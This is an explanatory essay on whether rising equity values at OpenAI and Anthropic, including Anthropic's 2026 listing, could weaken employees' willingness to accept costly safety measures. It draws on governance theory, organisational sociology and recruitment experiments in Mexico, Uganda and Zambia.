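# How rising equity value affects the safety priorities of AI lab employees

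## How much equity do AI lab employees hold, and how does it work?

Two of the most prominent AI labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both started with a stated mission of developing advanced AI safely and for general benefit, and both pay their staff heavily in equity, meaning ownership in the company. Its value has risen so fast that thousands of employees are now millionaires on paper, and hundreds hold more than $100 million each.

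Safety can cost a lab money, for example when it delays a release to finish testing or gives safety researchers computing power that could have gone to products. Employees who own part of the lab bear part of that cost. They also have some influence over whether the lab incurs it, because they run the tests, argue about these decisions internally and can leave for a competitor. If rising share values make employees less willing to accept such losses, a lab could become less cautious without changing its official policy.

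OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases because their employees hold equity in the AI lab itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind or Meta also receive shares, but in parent companies whose share price depends on advertising and much else besides AI.

### From grant to cash

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Young companies usually grant new staff options or restricted share units rather than shares themselves. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. If the share price has risen by the time the holder buys, they gain the difference; otherwise the option pays nothing. A restricted share unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free at a later date, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

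These grants vest, meaning that employees come to own them over time. At American technology companies, a grant usually vests over four years. None of it vests until the employee has stayed twelve months, a minimum period known as the cliff, so anyone who leaves earlier gets nothing. A quarter of the grant vests at twelve months, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Companies can choose other terms, and some have shortened the cliff to attract recruits.

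Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. The law firm Cooley's model wording for a prospectus classes shares from employee stock options and share units as "restricted securities", which holders may sell to the public only if the company registers them or a legal exemption applies. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that employees may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any to pay it.

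Companies relieve this pressure with tender offers, which let staff sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2025 buyback let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion.

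An initial public offering (IPO) opens trading in a company's shares to anyone. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that a rush of shares does not depress the price. Anthropic, which listed on November 19, 2026, chose a lock-up that opens in stages. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Until that report, they remain exposed to the share price on at least 90% of their stock. Further shares are released over the next year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report, according to the prospectus terms described in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

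### What staff sold before any listing

OpenAI has run tender offers more often than Anthropic. By June 2026 it had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson, who cites The Information's figures. A sale under discussion in 2023 became entangled with that November's staff revolt. The sales have grown quickly. A Chinese financial report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), gives $1.5 billion for a sale in 2024 and $6.6 billion for the one in October 2025, which valued OpenAI at $500 billion. If an unconfirmed count of about 600 sellers is right, they sold an average of $11 million each in October 2025.

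In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*, based on Bloomberg's reporting). Outside investors had bought the shares in earlier rounds. The price valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the $122 billion it had raised in March. Some accounts of the plan gave the same price as a $730 billion valuation, which excludes that new money.

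These totals show the cash that current and former employees received from selling shares, not the equity that current employees still hold. After a large sale, staff may have less wealth tied to the share price than before.

In February 2026, Anthropic opened a share sale for current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion. Gülen (2026) reported that the sale could reach $5 billion to $6 billion. The total fell short, and 金融界 offered as one possible reason that some employees expected a better price after a listing. Nine months later, the offer price did value Anthropic higher, at $1.5 trillion. Employees who waited may have done so out of confidence in the company, tax planning or simple greed, and the sale figures don't show which.

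### Who holds how much at Anthropic

Fore reported that Anthropic's employees together held about $232 billion in equity at the offer price of $83 a share, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Most news coverage repeated the $232 billion figure.

The published total of $232 billion can be roughly reproduced from the company's regulatory filings. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, each option carries a gain of $80.09. The options are then worth $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion. The published figure is therefore a calculation from outstanding awards, not a survey of employees' wealth. It probably includes grants that have not yet vested.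 It may also include options that people kept after leaving, in which case dividing by the current headcount overstates the average. It may exclude shares that staff already own outright, which would understate the average.

*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives a larger total of $433 billion because it includes the seven cofounders and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17 instead of the offer price. The cofounders hold around $20 billion each and have pledged to donate 80% of it. The same article put the staff total at about $350 billion after the shares had slipped to $88. Scaling $433 billion to that price gives about $390 billion, so the lower figure is probably based on a different count.

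Headcounts vary for similar reasons. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026. The 5,100 in some headlines is an estimate of how many employees became millionaires on paper (Firoz, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*). Older figures are far lower because the company was smaller. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, counted 300 employees in what appears to have been late 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year, and Anthropic had just over 800 at the time of its 2025 buyback. Even if all 800 stayed, about 85% of the staff at the listing had joined in the previous year and a half.

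The average of $44 million is misleading mainly because of that growth. Early employees received options when the company was worth very little, and a small group of them holds a large part of the total. Hill, an investment firm that models private-company holdings, estimated that 598 non-founder employees hold at least $100 million each, while CNBC counted at least 400. By Hill's estimate, 11% of the workforce holds at least $60 billion, a quarter of the total, and the true share must be higher because many of them hold well over $100 million. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which puts the median holding somewhere near $10 million, about a quarter of the mean.

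Ten million dollars is still an extraordinary sum for a typical employee. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and about 400 of its current and former employees passed $100 million, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic produced at least as many such employees at a lower valuation.

### What a fall in the price costs

An employee with the average holding of $44 million and a salary of $400,000 loses $4.4 million, or eleven years of salary, if the share price falls by 10%. Shares can fall that much without a crisis. On Anthropic's second day of trading, they dropped from $97.17 to $88.30, about 9%, and a holding worth $44 million at the offer price lost $4.7 million by the close. A decision that moves the share price therefore affects this employee's wealth far more than any raise or bonus could. Even after a 10% fall, though, the employee would still have about $40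 million, more than enough to live on.

Labs commonly promise equity as a dollar amount and convert it into shares at the current valuation, so a recent hire who joined at a high valuation gets fewer shares for the same dollar amount. Suppose three people each received $1 million in share units on different dates. The table below uses a company value of $1.5 trillion at the listing. The February 2026 valuation is from the staff sale, and the May 2026 valuation is from a funding round that Fortune (2026) reported.

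| Grant priced in | Valuation at the time | Worth at the listing | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24.4 million | $2.4 million |
| February 2026 | $350 billion | $4.3 million | $430,000 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.55 million | $155,000 |

The results are upper limits because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime, which reduced the percentage of the company each existing share represents, but the pattern still holds. The earlier hire received their grant fourteen months before the last one and has about sixteen times as much at stake. Under a one-year cliff, the person who joined in May 2026 would not yet own any of their grant.

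Options widen the difference. If the share price falls from $83 to $74.70, an option with an exercise price of $2.91 loses about a tenth of its value. An option with an exercise price of $53, roughly in line with the May valuation, is worth $30 at the offer price of $83 and loses $8.30, more than a quarter of its value. The recent hire therefore has less money at risk but can lose a larger proportion of it.

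The recent hire also depends more on future growth. If Anthropic's share price halved, the employee from March 2025 would still have made twelve times the original grant, while the one from May 2026 would have less than the company promised. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Someone who joins at that price will get rich only if the company comes close to doing that.

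### Safety priority as a trade-off

To examine whether these sums change employees' attitudes to safety, we define a person's safety priority as how much commercial value they would give up, or have the lab give up, to reduce the risk from the lab's AI. Suppose a lab could postpone a new model by six months to study a worrying test result, but the delay would lower its share price. An employee who would support the delay if the share price fell by 10%, but not if it fell by 30%, has a higher safety priority than a colleague who would drop the idea if it fell by 2%.

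Stated concern about AI risk is different from willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it. Saying that AI could be catastrophic requires no sacrifice, and people who say it can disagree entirely about what to give up. One employee may think the danger is grave but oppose any delay because a less careful competitor would take the lead. Another may think disaster is unlikely but accept a large loss to make it even less likely. If 90% of a lab's staff said in a survey that they were worried, the result would not show which kind of employee the lab has.

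The same gap appears at the company level. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to list shares, commits the company to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A prospectus is written for investors, so its tone is weak evidence about what the staff would accept.

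Better evidence comes from choices that cost employees money, such as leaving before a grant vests or backing a delay that will hurt the shares. Anthropic's employees may get to vote on some of these choices. The company is issuing them a special class of stock that has no financial value but carries a vote on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the independent trust that appoints most of the board. But the same choice can cost one employee much more than another. A delay that cuts the share price by 10% costs the average holder $4.4 million and the May 2026 recruit $155,000, so the recruit might vote for it and the average holder against it even if they care about safety equally.

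## By what routes could equity change a workforce's priorities?

Equity could lower the average safety priority of a lab's staff in three ways. It may attract recruits who care less about safety than existing staff (the hiring effect). The people who leave may care more about safety than those who stay (the retention effect). Owning shares may also change what employees believe about the risks, or how far they will act on those beliefs (the vested-interest effect).

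### How the three effects add up

To count these effects, call an employee "safety-first" if they would support a delay that cut the share price by 10%. After a period of growth, the proportion of safety-first staff is:

(S + R − D − C) ÷ (N + H − L)

The lab starts with N employees, of whom S are safety-first. H people join, including R who are safety-first, and L people leave, including D who are safety-first. C is the number of remaining staff who stop being safety-first, minus the number who become so. The formula is an accounting identity, so it shows where a change happened but not what caused it.

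The table applies it to a lab with invented numbers.

| Stage | Safety-first staff | All staff | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| The lab hires 4,800 people, half of them safety-first | 2,800 | 5,300 | 53% |
| 100 of the original safety-first staff leave | 2,700 | 5,200 | 52% |
| A tenth of the remaining safety-first staff change their view | 2,430 | 5,200 | 47% |

Most of the fall comes from hiring rather than from staff changing their minds, but this depends on how fast the lab grows. If the lab had hired only 50 people, half of them safety-first, hiring would have lowered the proportion of safety-first staff by less than 3 points, while a tenth of them changing their view would have lowered it by nearly 8. The vested-interest effect therefore matters more once a lab stops growing quickly.

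The size of the retention effect depends on whether resignations or hires are counted first. If the 100 resignations come before the hiring, they lower the original workforce's figure from 80% to 75%, a fall of five percentage points instead of one. The final figure is the same either way, but the later hiring hides most of the loss. A headcount also gives everyone equal weight, but the 100 who left might have included the people who ran the safety tests.

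Equity also does not account for the whole hiring effect. A growing lab needs salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who may be less interested in AI risk than its first researchers were, however the lab pays them. Suppose that 55% of recruits would have been safety-first if the shares had been worth little. The proportion of safety-first employees after hiring would then have been 57% instead of 53%, so equity would account for less than 5 points of the 27-point fall.

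### Who joins and who leaves

The hiring and retention effects resemble the attraction-selection-attrition model, which the psychologist Ben Schneider proposed in 1987. *Selecting for Fit* (Billsberry, 2004) describes its three steps: organisations attract people who share their values, recruiters choose applicants who share them, and employees who find they do not share them leave. Schneider predicted that an organisation's staff would grow more alike over time.

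On its own, this process should protect a safety-focused lab, because people worried about AI would keep applying and people who found the caution tiresome would leave. Equity could disrupt this by giving people with other priorities a strong reason to apply. Once enough of them had joined, the same process would work against safety, because recruiters would favour people like the new majority and safety-first employees would no longer fit in.

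The evidence for the model is uneven. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed by organisation and by industry. The model predicts this, but the finding does not show which step produced the differences. Billsberry tested the selection step directly by comparing the values of 412 applicants with those of the nine British utility companies they applied to. Applicants did slightly better if their values matched those of the people already in the department, but matching the company's values as senior managers described them made no difference. The effect appeared only where applicants met recruiters face to face.

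Evidence for the attraction step is also thin. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. According to Billsberry, many more studies support the attrition step. The research is therefore strongest on departures, although hiring could change a fast-growing lab's workforce far more.

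Jackson and Chung (2008) also point out, in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, that personality and values vary with occupation, so researchers who do not record people's jobs can mistake a difference between occupations for a difference in character. If a survey found less concern about safety among a lab's recent recruits, the reason might only be that more of them work in sales. A fair comparison would match recent recruits with longer-serving employees in the same occupation.

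### What success does to the people inside

In *Oligarchy* (1970), a set of extracts from his 1911 book, the sociologist Robert Michels described a similar change in Europe's socialist parties. Local organisers in the early German movement kept their ordinary jobs and received little or nothing for party work, but full-time officials later replaced them. The security of these posts attracted ambitious members, which is a hiring effect, and Michels thought that holding office also changed the officials. Members came to see the organisation as the only means of achieving socialism, and so as something they must never sacrifice. He expected even the most revolutionary party to become conservative eventually.

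Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises much of Michels's theory but accepts that workers who became full-time officials usually left the working class and became relatively affluent. Like the party members Michels described, AI lab employees who believe their lab must stay at the forefront to make AI safe might come to treat its commercial success as a safety goal in itself.

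In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Robert Merton, another sociologist, called a related process the "displacement of goals". He was writing about rules, not profit or survival. Officials learn to follow rules because the organisation needs reliable work, and gradually come to value the rules for their own sake. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of residence, although he had spent that time on an American ship and at an American base.

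Merton also warned against explaining all resistance to change by vested interests, since officials take pride in their established ways of working. The same caution applies to AI labs, where an engineer who has spent a year on a model may oppose a delay out of pride in the work, even if they own no shares.

### When owners stop feeling responsible

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain how a company can neglect its social aims even when most of its owners care about them. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, imagine a company that can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 in a way that does $60 of damage to outsiders. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight, λ, between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (counting it as fully as profit). A shareholder votes for the clean option if:

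clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

With these numbers, they vote for it only if λ is above five-sixths.

In this model, the number of shares a voter owns doesn't affect how they vote. Hart and Zingales assume that someone with 1% of the shares receives 1% of the profit and feels responsible for 1% of the damage, so the size of the holding cancels out. If AI lab employees thought this way, a person with $44 million in shares would vote the same way as a colleague with $1 million and the same λ.

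The result changes if a person's sense of responsibility does not grow with their holding. Suppose an employee would give up at most $1 million to avert a particular danger, however much they owned. With $5 million in shares, they would support a delay that cut the share price by 10%, because it would cost them $500,000. With $44 million, the same delay would cost $4.4 million, so they would oppose it. The largest price fall they would accept shrinks from 20% to about 2%, although they care about the danger as much as before.

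Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for what happens when such a company is open to a takeover. Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company, plans to run it the dirty way, and announces that shareholders who refuse will later have to sell for less. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and accept. A board that fears such a bid has a reason to choose the dirty option first. American law now makes such takeovers difficult, and Hart and Zingales accept that the drift may have weakened. They think it continues where directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

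Employees can lose their sense of responsibility in the same way without a takeover. An engineer who is one of 5,300 staff may conclude that objecting to a hasty release would achieve nothing. Hart and Zingales assume, however, that people vote as if their own vote will decide the result. If that is right, a lab's staff might vote for caution but let a hasty release go ahead when each of them has to object alone.

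### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, credits Professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in 2023. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders, OpenAI by putting a nonprofit board in charge and Anthropic by letting a trust choose most of its directors. But both gave equity to employees and to large technology companies that supplied the computing power they needed to operate.

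An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but a lab's researchers can stop its work by leaving together. The chapter calls groups with this kind of power "superstakeholders". Equity gives the researchers a reason to use that power in favour of profit. The chapter applies this argument to the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023, though it presents this account as speculation.

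Equity can also change how much risk employees want the company to take. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* contrasts employees who hold equity with staff who earn only a salary, who gain little if a risky decision succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Michels's party officials were salaried staff of this kind, which helps explain why he expected them to become conservative. Shareholders have no limit on what they can gain from success, and skilled AI developers can easily find another job if the company fails.

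This reasoning applies more to a recent recruit whose shares have yet to grow than to an early employee who is already rich. The early employee has a fortune to protect and might prefer the company to take fewer risks. The argument also does not show how staff will use their power, because researchers who can stop a lab's work to protect its share price can also stop it over safety.

### How equity could strengthen safety priorities

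Shareholders have a financial reason to prevent accidents that would damage the company. Suppose a release carries a 30% chance of an accident that would halve the share price. The expected loss is 15%, so an owner who cared only about money would accept a delay that lowered the price by 10% if it removed the danger. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be only 5%, and the same owner would release the model without the delay.

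The share price does not reflect harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. An accident that harmed millions of people but cost the company little would barely affect the price. Equity also adds little motive to prevent a catastrophe that would endanger everyone, since employees without shares want to survive too.

Timing weakens the financial motive further. An employee who expects to sell within three years has little financial reason to prevent an accident ten years away. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the same problem for share awards tied to safety results.

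Wealth might also free people to act on principle. An employee with $10 million can resign in protest without needing another salary. Hart and Zingales also mention the possibility that morality is a "normal good", meaning something people choose more of as they get richer.

Wealth then strengthens someone's safety priority if their willingness to pay grows faster than their holding, and weakens it if slower. The employee in the earlier example would give up $1 million when they had $5 million in shares, or 20% of their holding. If they would give up $15 million once they had $44 million, that share would rise to about 34%. If they would give up only $3 million, it would fall to about 7%, even though the dollar amount had tripled.

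The effect of equity also depends on whether the employee has sold it. Both unsold shares and money from a tender offer make an employee more independent, but only the shares give them more to lose from a delay. If the normal-good theory is right, employees should become more willing to support costly safety measures after a large sale.

### Telling equity apart from other causes

A lab's priorities could drift for reasons unrelated to its employees' equity. The table lists the main alternatives and what we would expect to see if each were the primary cause.

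| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Equity | The change is largest among staff with the most unsold stock, and partly reverses after they sell |
| Competition | Staff with little equity change as much as those with a lot, and caution returns when rivals slow down |
| Investors and suppliers | The lab's decisions change more than its employees' private views, especially around funding rounds |
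| Government pressure | Changes follow particular official demands and appear at every lab that receives them |
| Size | Large organisations that issue no shares change in the same way |
| Honest change of view | Outside researchers with no shares change their minds at about the same time |

Competition is the hardest of these to separate from equity, and it does not always make companies less careful. In one of Hart and Zingales's examples, a company can make a product by a dirty method or a clean one. Suppose the dirty method costs $6 a unit and the clean one costs $8. At a price of $10, choosing the clean method costs the owners $2 a unit. If competition drives the price down to $7, a clean company would have to close, but its owners would lose only the $1 a unit they could have earned with the dirty method. Employees might still vote for the dirty method to save their jobs.

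Hart and Zingales reach a less hopeful result for a market with two companies. If one company already uses the dirty method and can undercut the other, the clean company may lose its customers while the damage happens anyway, perhaps on a larger scale. A lab employee who opposes a delay because a careless rival would take the lead makes the same argument. Someone with no equity could sincerely believe it, but a large holding gives an employee a reason not to question it.

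Google DeepMind offers one way to test the effect of equity, because its researchers compete with those at OpenAI and Anthropic but hold shares in a much larger company. Suppose that AI accounts for a fifth of the parent company's value and a delay cuts the value of the AI business by 10%. The parent's shares would fall by only 2%, so an employee would lose a fifth as much as someone with an equally large holding in an AI-only company. If equity changes employees' priorities, the change should therefore be smaller at Google DeepMind. The labs also differ in their history, management and recruitment, so a single survey of all three would prove little. Tracking whether their employees' priorities diverged as the value of OpenAI and Anthropic rose would be more informative. The difference in employees' exposure would shrink if AI came to make up most of the parent's value.

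Comparing employees within one lab avoids many of the differences between labs. Two Anthropic engineers hired three months apart to do the same job face the same competitors, investors and government, but the rise in the company's valuation can leave the earlier recruit with far more stock. If, in many such pairs, the two engineers had similar views when hired and the one with more stock became less willing to accept a delay, equity would be the most likely explanation.

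## Does higher pay attract people who care less about the mission?

Higher pay sometimes attracts people who care less about an organisation's mission. Field experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia varied the rewards that job advertisements promised. In Uganda, the promise of higher earnings discouraged the most socially motivated candidates. In Mexico, a higher wage attracted applicants who were slightly more public-spirited. In Zambia, the promise of better career prospects may have attracted less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired were as public-spirited as those hired without that promise.

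### Why a mission can replace some pay

The economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), model a worker whose effort determines the chance that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Some workers also care about the result for its own sake, and they work harder for the same bonus:

effort = bonus + motivation

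Effort here is the probability of success, and motivation is the value the worker places on success apart from the money. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus for the employer to pay is:

bonus = (value of success to the employer − motivation) ÷ 2

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, in the model's units. The employer offers a worker who cares only about money a bonus of 0.3, and the project has a 30% chance of success. It offers a worker with a motivation of 0.2 a bonus of only 0.2, but that worker puts in more effort, so the chance of success is 40%.

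Competition for staff pushes the bonus up. When other employers offer more, a mission-driven employer has to pay enough to keep its workers, although motivated workers will still accept less than they could earn elsewhere, by the amount they value the mission. Besley and Ghatak cite American nonprofit hospitals, which tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as market competition increased. High pay at a safety-focused lab could therefore be a response to rivals' offers, even if the lab's commitment to safety has not changed.

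In this model, employers can see who is motivated. Real recruiters can't, so low pay might be useful as a filter. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, set out a simple version of this argument, in which a person takes a job if:

pay + value of the mission to them > value of their best alternative

If an AI lab offered $300,000 a year to engineers who could earn $400,000 elsewhere, only those who valued its mission at more than $100,000 a year would accept. If it raised the offer to $410,000, engineers who didn't care about the mission would accept too.

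The filter depends on the gap between the lab's offer and a candidate's alternatives, so it may differ by occupation. AI researchers can get very large offers from several labs, and those who choose a safety-focused one may still be motivated partly by its mission. A salesperson's other options probably pay much less than a leading lab does, so the mission has little influence on the choice. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies in August 2026, including about 90 in sales and over 60 in AI research and engineering.

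### Mexico: higher wages, slightly more public spirit

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned 65 of 106 recruitment sites to offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) and the other 41 to offer 3,750 pesos.

The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation. It measured motivation with a standard questionnaire, on which applicants rated their agreement with statements about public service, compassion and self-sacrifice.

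The higher wage attracted more capable applicants, who had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, reports that they also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation. That difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant at a high-wage site would outscore about 54% of those at low-wage sites.

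This contradicts the simple filter argument, which depends on people's earning power being unrelated to their motivation. Dal Bó and colleagues show that the prediction can reverse if capable people also tend to be more public-spirited, because a higher wage then attracts people who have better alternatives and tend to be more motivated.

The measure of motivation is weakened because applicants for a public job have a reason to exaggerate their public spirit. The researchers did not tell applicants whether the questionnaire would affect their chances. The researchers argue that exaggeration was probably limited and, more importantly, unrelated to the wage on offer.

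The government then grouped applicants who had met a minimum intelligence score by wage and test results, and made job offers at random within each group. It did not select for motivation, so the people it hired should have resembled the eligible applicants. J-PAL notes that the study did not examine how well they did the job.

### Uganda: high earnings as a warning sign

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell soap, medicines and other goods for a small profit. Their earnings vary widely, so BRAC could truthfully describe the job's pay in different ways.

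J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes the three leaflets, which mentioned monthly earnings of up to 200,000 shillings ($59), up to 30,000 shillings ($9), and at least 7,000 shillings ($2). In one part of the experiment, 6,845 women read a leaflet and answered questions about the job. In the other, 4,863 women read a leaflet and could apply for the job.

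About 47% of women who read the high-pay leaflet thought the job put earning money and other private goals ahead of social ones, compared with 40% in the comparison group. The leaflet also attracted more applicants, about three per vacancy instead of two. But when the advertised pay was high, women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply, while women who had never done so were more likely to.

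The people BRAC appointed differed in the same way. Promoters recruited with the low-pay leaflet carried out more checks on mothers before and after birth. After two years, those recruited with the high-pay leaflet were 14 percentage points (72%) more likely to have quit, which implies that about 33% of them left, compared with 19% of the low-pay group.

Some of those women may have left for reasons unrelated to their motivation. A woman who joined after reading that she could earn $59 a month would probably have been disappointed by what she actually made. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) attribute Deserranno's 14-point difference to a "negative surprise on earnings". The women's decisions about whether to apply are better evidence of a hiring effect, because they made those decisions before finding out what they would actually earn.

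### Zambia: different applicants, similar recruits

Ashraf and colleagues ran an experiment in 2010, when Zambia's government was creating a new post for rural health workers. The experiment varied the career prospects it advertised rather than pay. Posters in half of the 48 districts presented the job as a way to "boost your career" and perhaps become a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half presented it as a way to serve the community.

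The researchers measured how much each applicant identified with the community and wanted to stay there. Applicants averaged 2.34 in the career districts and 2.51 in the community districts. The career posters seemed to attract less public-spirited people, as the filter argument predicts, although a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. They also attracted people with better exam results.

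Yet the people the local selection panels chose averaged 2.55 in both groups. Picking names at random would typically have given 2.46 in the career districts and 2.54 in the community districts. The panels gave some weight to public spirit but much more to skills, and the most skilled applicants were about equally public-spirited under either poster.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with the same comparison between a job and its alternatives. Very able people could earn more elsewhere, so those who still apply for a modestly paid health job must care about the work. Better career prospects mostly lower average motivation among the less able applicants, whom the panels reject anyway.

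All recruits learned about the career prospects after they joined, then trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should reflect who applied and was chosen rather than different incentives on the job. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by a quarter in the communities they served.

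### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Effect of better rewards on applicants | How the employer chose | Effect on recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Slightly more public-spirited | At random, above a minimum test score | Probably similar to the effect on applicants |
| Uganda | Fewer past health volunteers | A BRAC officer interviewed and appointed | More quit and performance was worse |
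| Zambia | Possibly less public-spirited | Local panels favoured skills | Equally public-spirited and more productive |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the advertisements implied about the work. Ugandan women knew little about the promoter's job and took high earnings as a sign that it was mainly commercial. In Zambia, new recruits divided 50 beans among the job's possible benefits. Those from the career districts put more on career advancement, but the posters had not changed how much recruits expected to be paid.

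How employers chose candidates also mattered. Three of the five members of each Zambian panel came from the neighbourhood health committee and may have known the candidates personally, whereas an interviewer at an AI lab usually has only a few hours with a stranger. The recruitment results of a later experiment in Sierra Leone were also discouraging. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "no good news" from them in their slides for *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, although community monitoring and financial incentives did help.

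### How far these wages are from lab equity

The experiments offered far less money than labs pay, and none offered anyone enough to stop working. The higher Mexican wage added $125 a month. Zambian health workers started on $290 a month, and an entry-level nurse earned $530. Anthropic has offered staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 a year, before any equity.

The reassuring result in Zambia was that the most able applicants were also public-spirited. That happened because they could have earned more elsewhere. If a lab pays more than almost anyone could earn elsewhere, able people have a reason to apply whether or not they care about safety, so hiring the most talented candidates no longer brings in the most committed ones.

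The average Anthropic holding of $44 million overstates the financial appeal of joining, because new recruits get far smaller grants and can only hope that these grow as earlier ones did. Equity is therefore likely to change recruitment most when outsiders expect the share price to keep rising, which may not be when existing staff are richest.

The experiments also measured public spirit rather than how much people prioritize safety, so an engineer who volunteers every weekend could score well and still oppose delaying a new model by six months for safety reasons.

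### Anthropic's question about worthless stock

If pay no longer filters applicants, a lab has to find another way to judge their motives. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, conducted by an employee nominated for the task. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic one day abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

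It is not clear how standard this question is. A former employee told Axios that the company gives interviewers suggested questions but not a full script. Other applicants remembered a more general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue.

Accounts also differ on when it began. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. Both could be true if the former employees had left by then. The culture interview itself is older, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held one since its founding.

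Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to one of Axios's sources. This is a second-hand account of an opinion, so it is weak evidence that recruits' motives have changed.

### Can an answer that costs nothing reveal commitment?

A candidate doesn't have to give up any shares to tell an interviewer that they would accept worthless stock. Suppose half of a lab's candidates are safety-first (willing to support a costly delay), and 95% of these give the answer the interviewer wants. If 40% of the other candidates also give that answer, about 70% of those who pass will be safety-first. But if the question becomes well known and 80% of the others learn what to say, the figure falls to 54%, barely above the 50% the lab would get by ignoring the answers.

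Candidates have a strong financial reason to prepare for interviews. Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, whose company sells interview preparation, said that it could raise a candidate's salary by $200,000. At that salary difference, $4,000 of coaching would pay for itself within a year if it improved the chance of getting the job by two percentage points. Much of the coaching may be technical, since it includes mock interviews with engineers, but candidates can also ask about the culture interview.

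Asking the question may even penalise honest candidates. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told an interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. Almost anyone would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including people who would still vote to give it up. If interviewers reject candidates who admit this, they may favour people who tell an employer what it wants to hear, and such people seem unlikely to object to an unsafe release.

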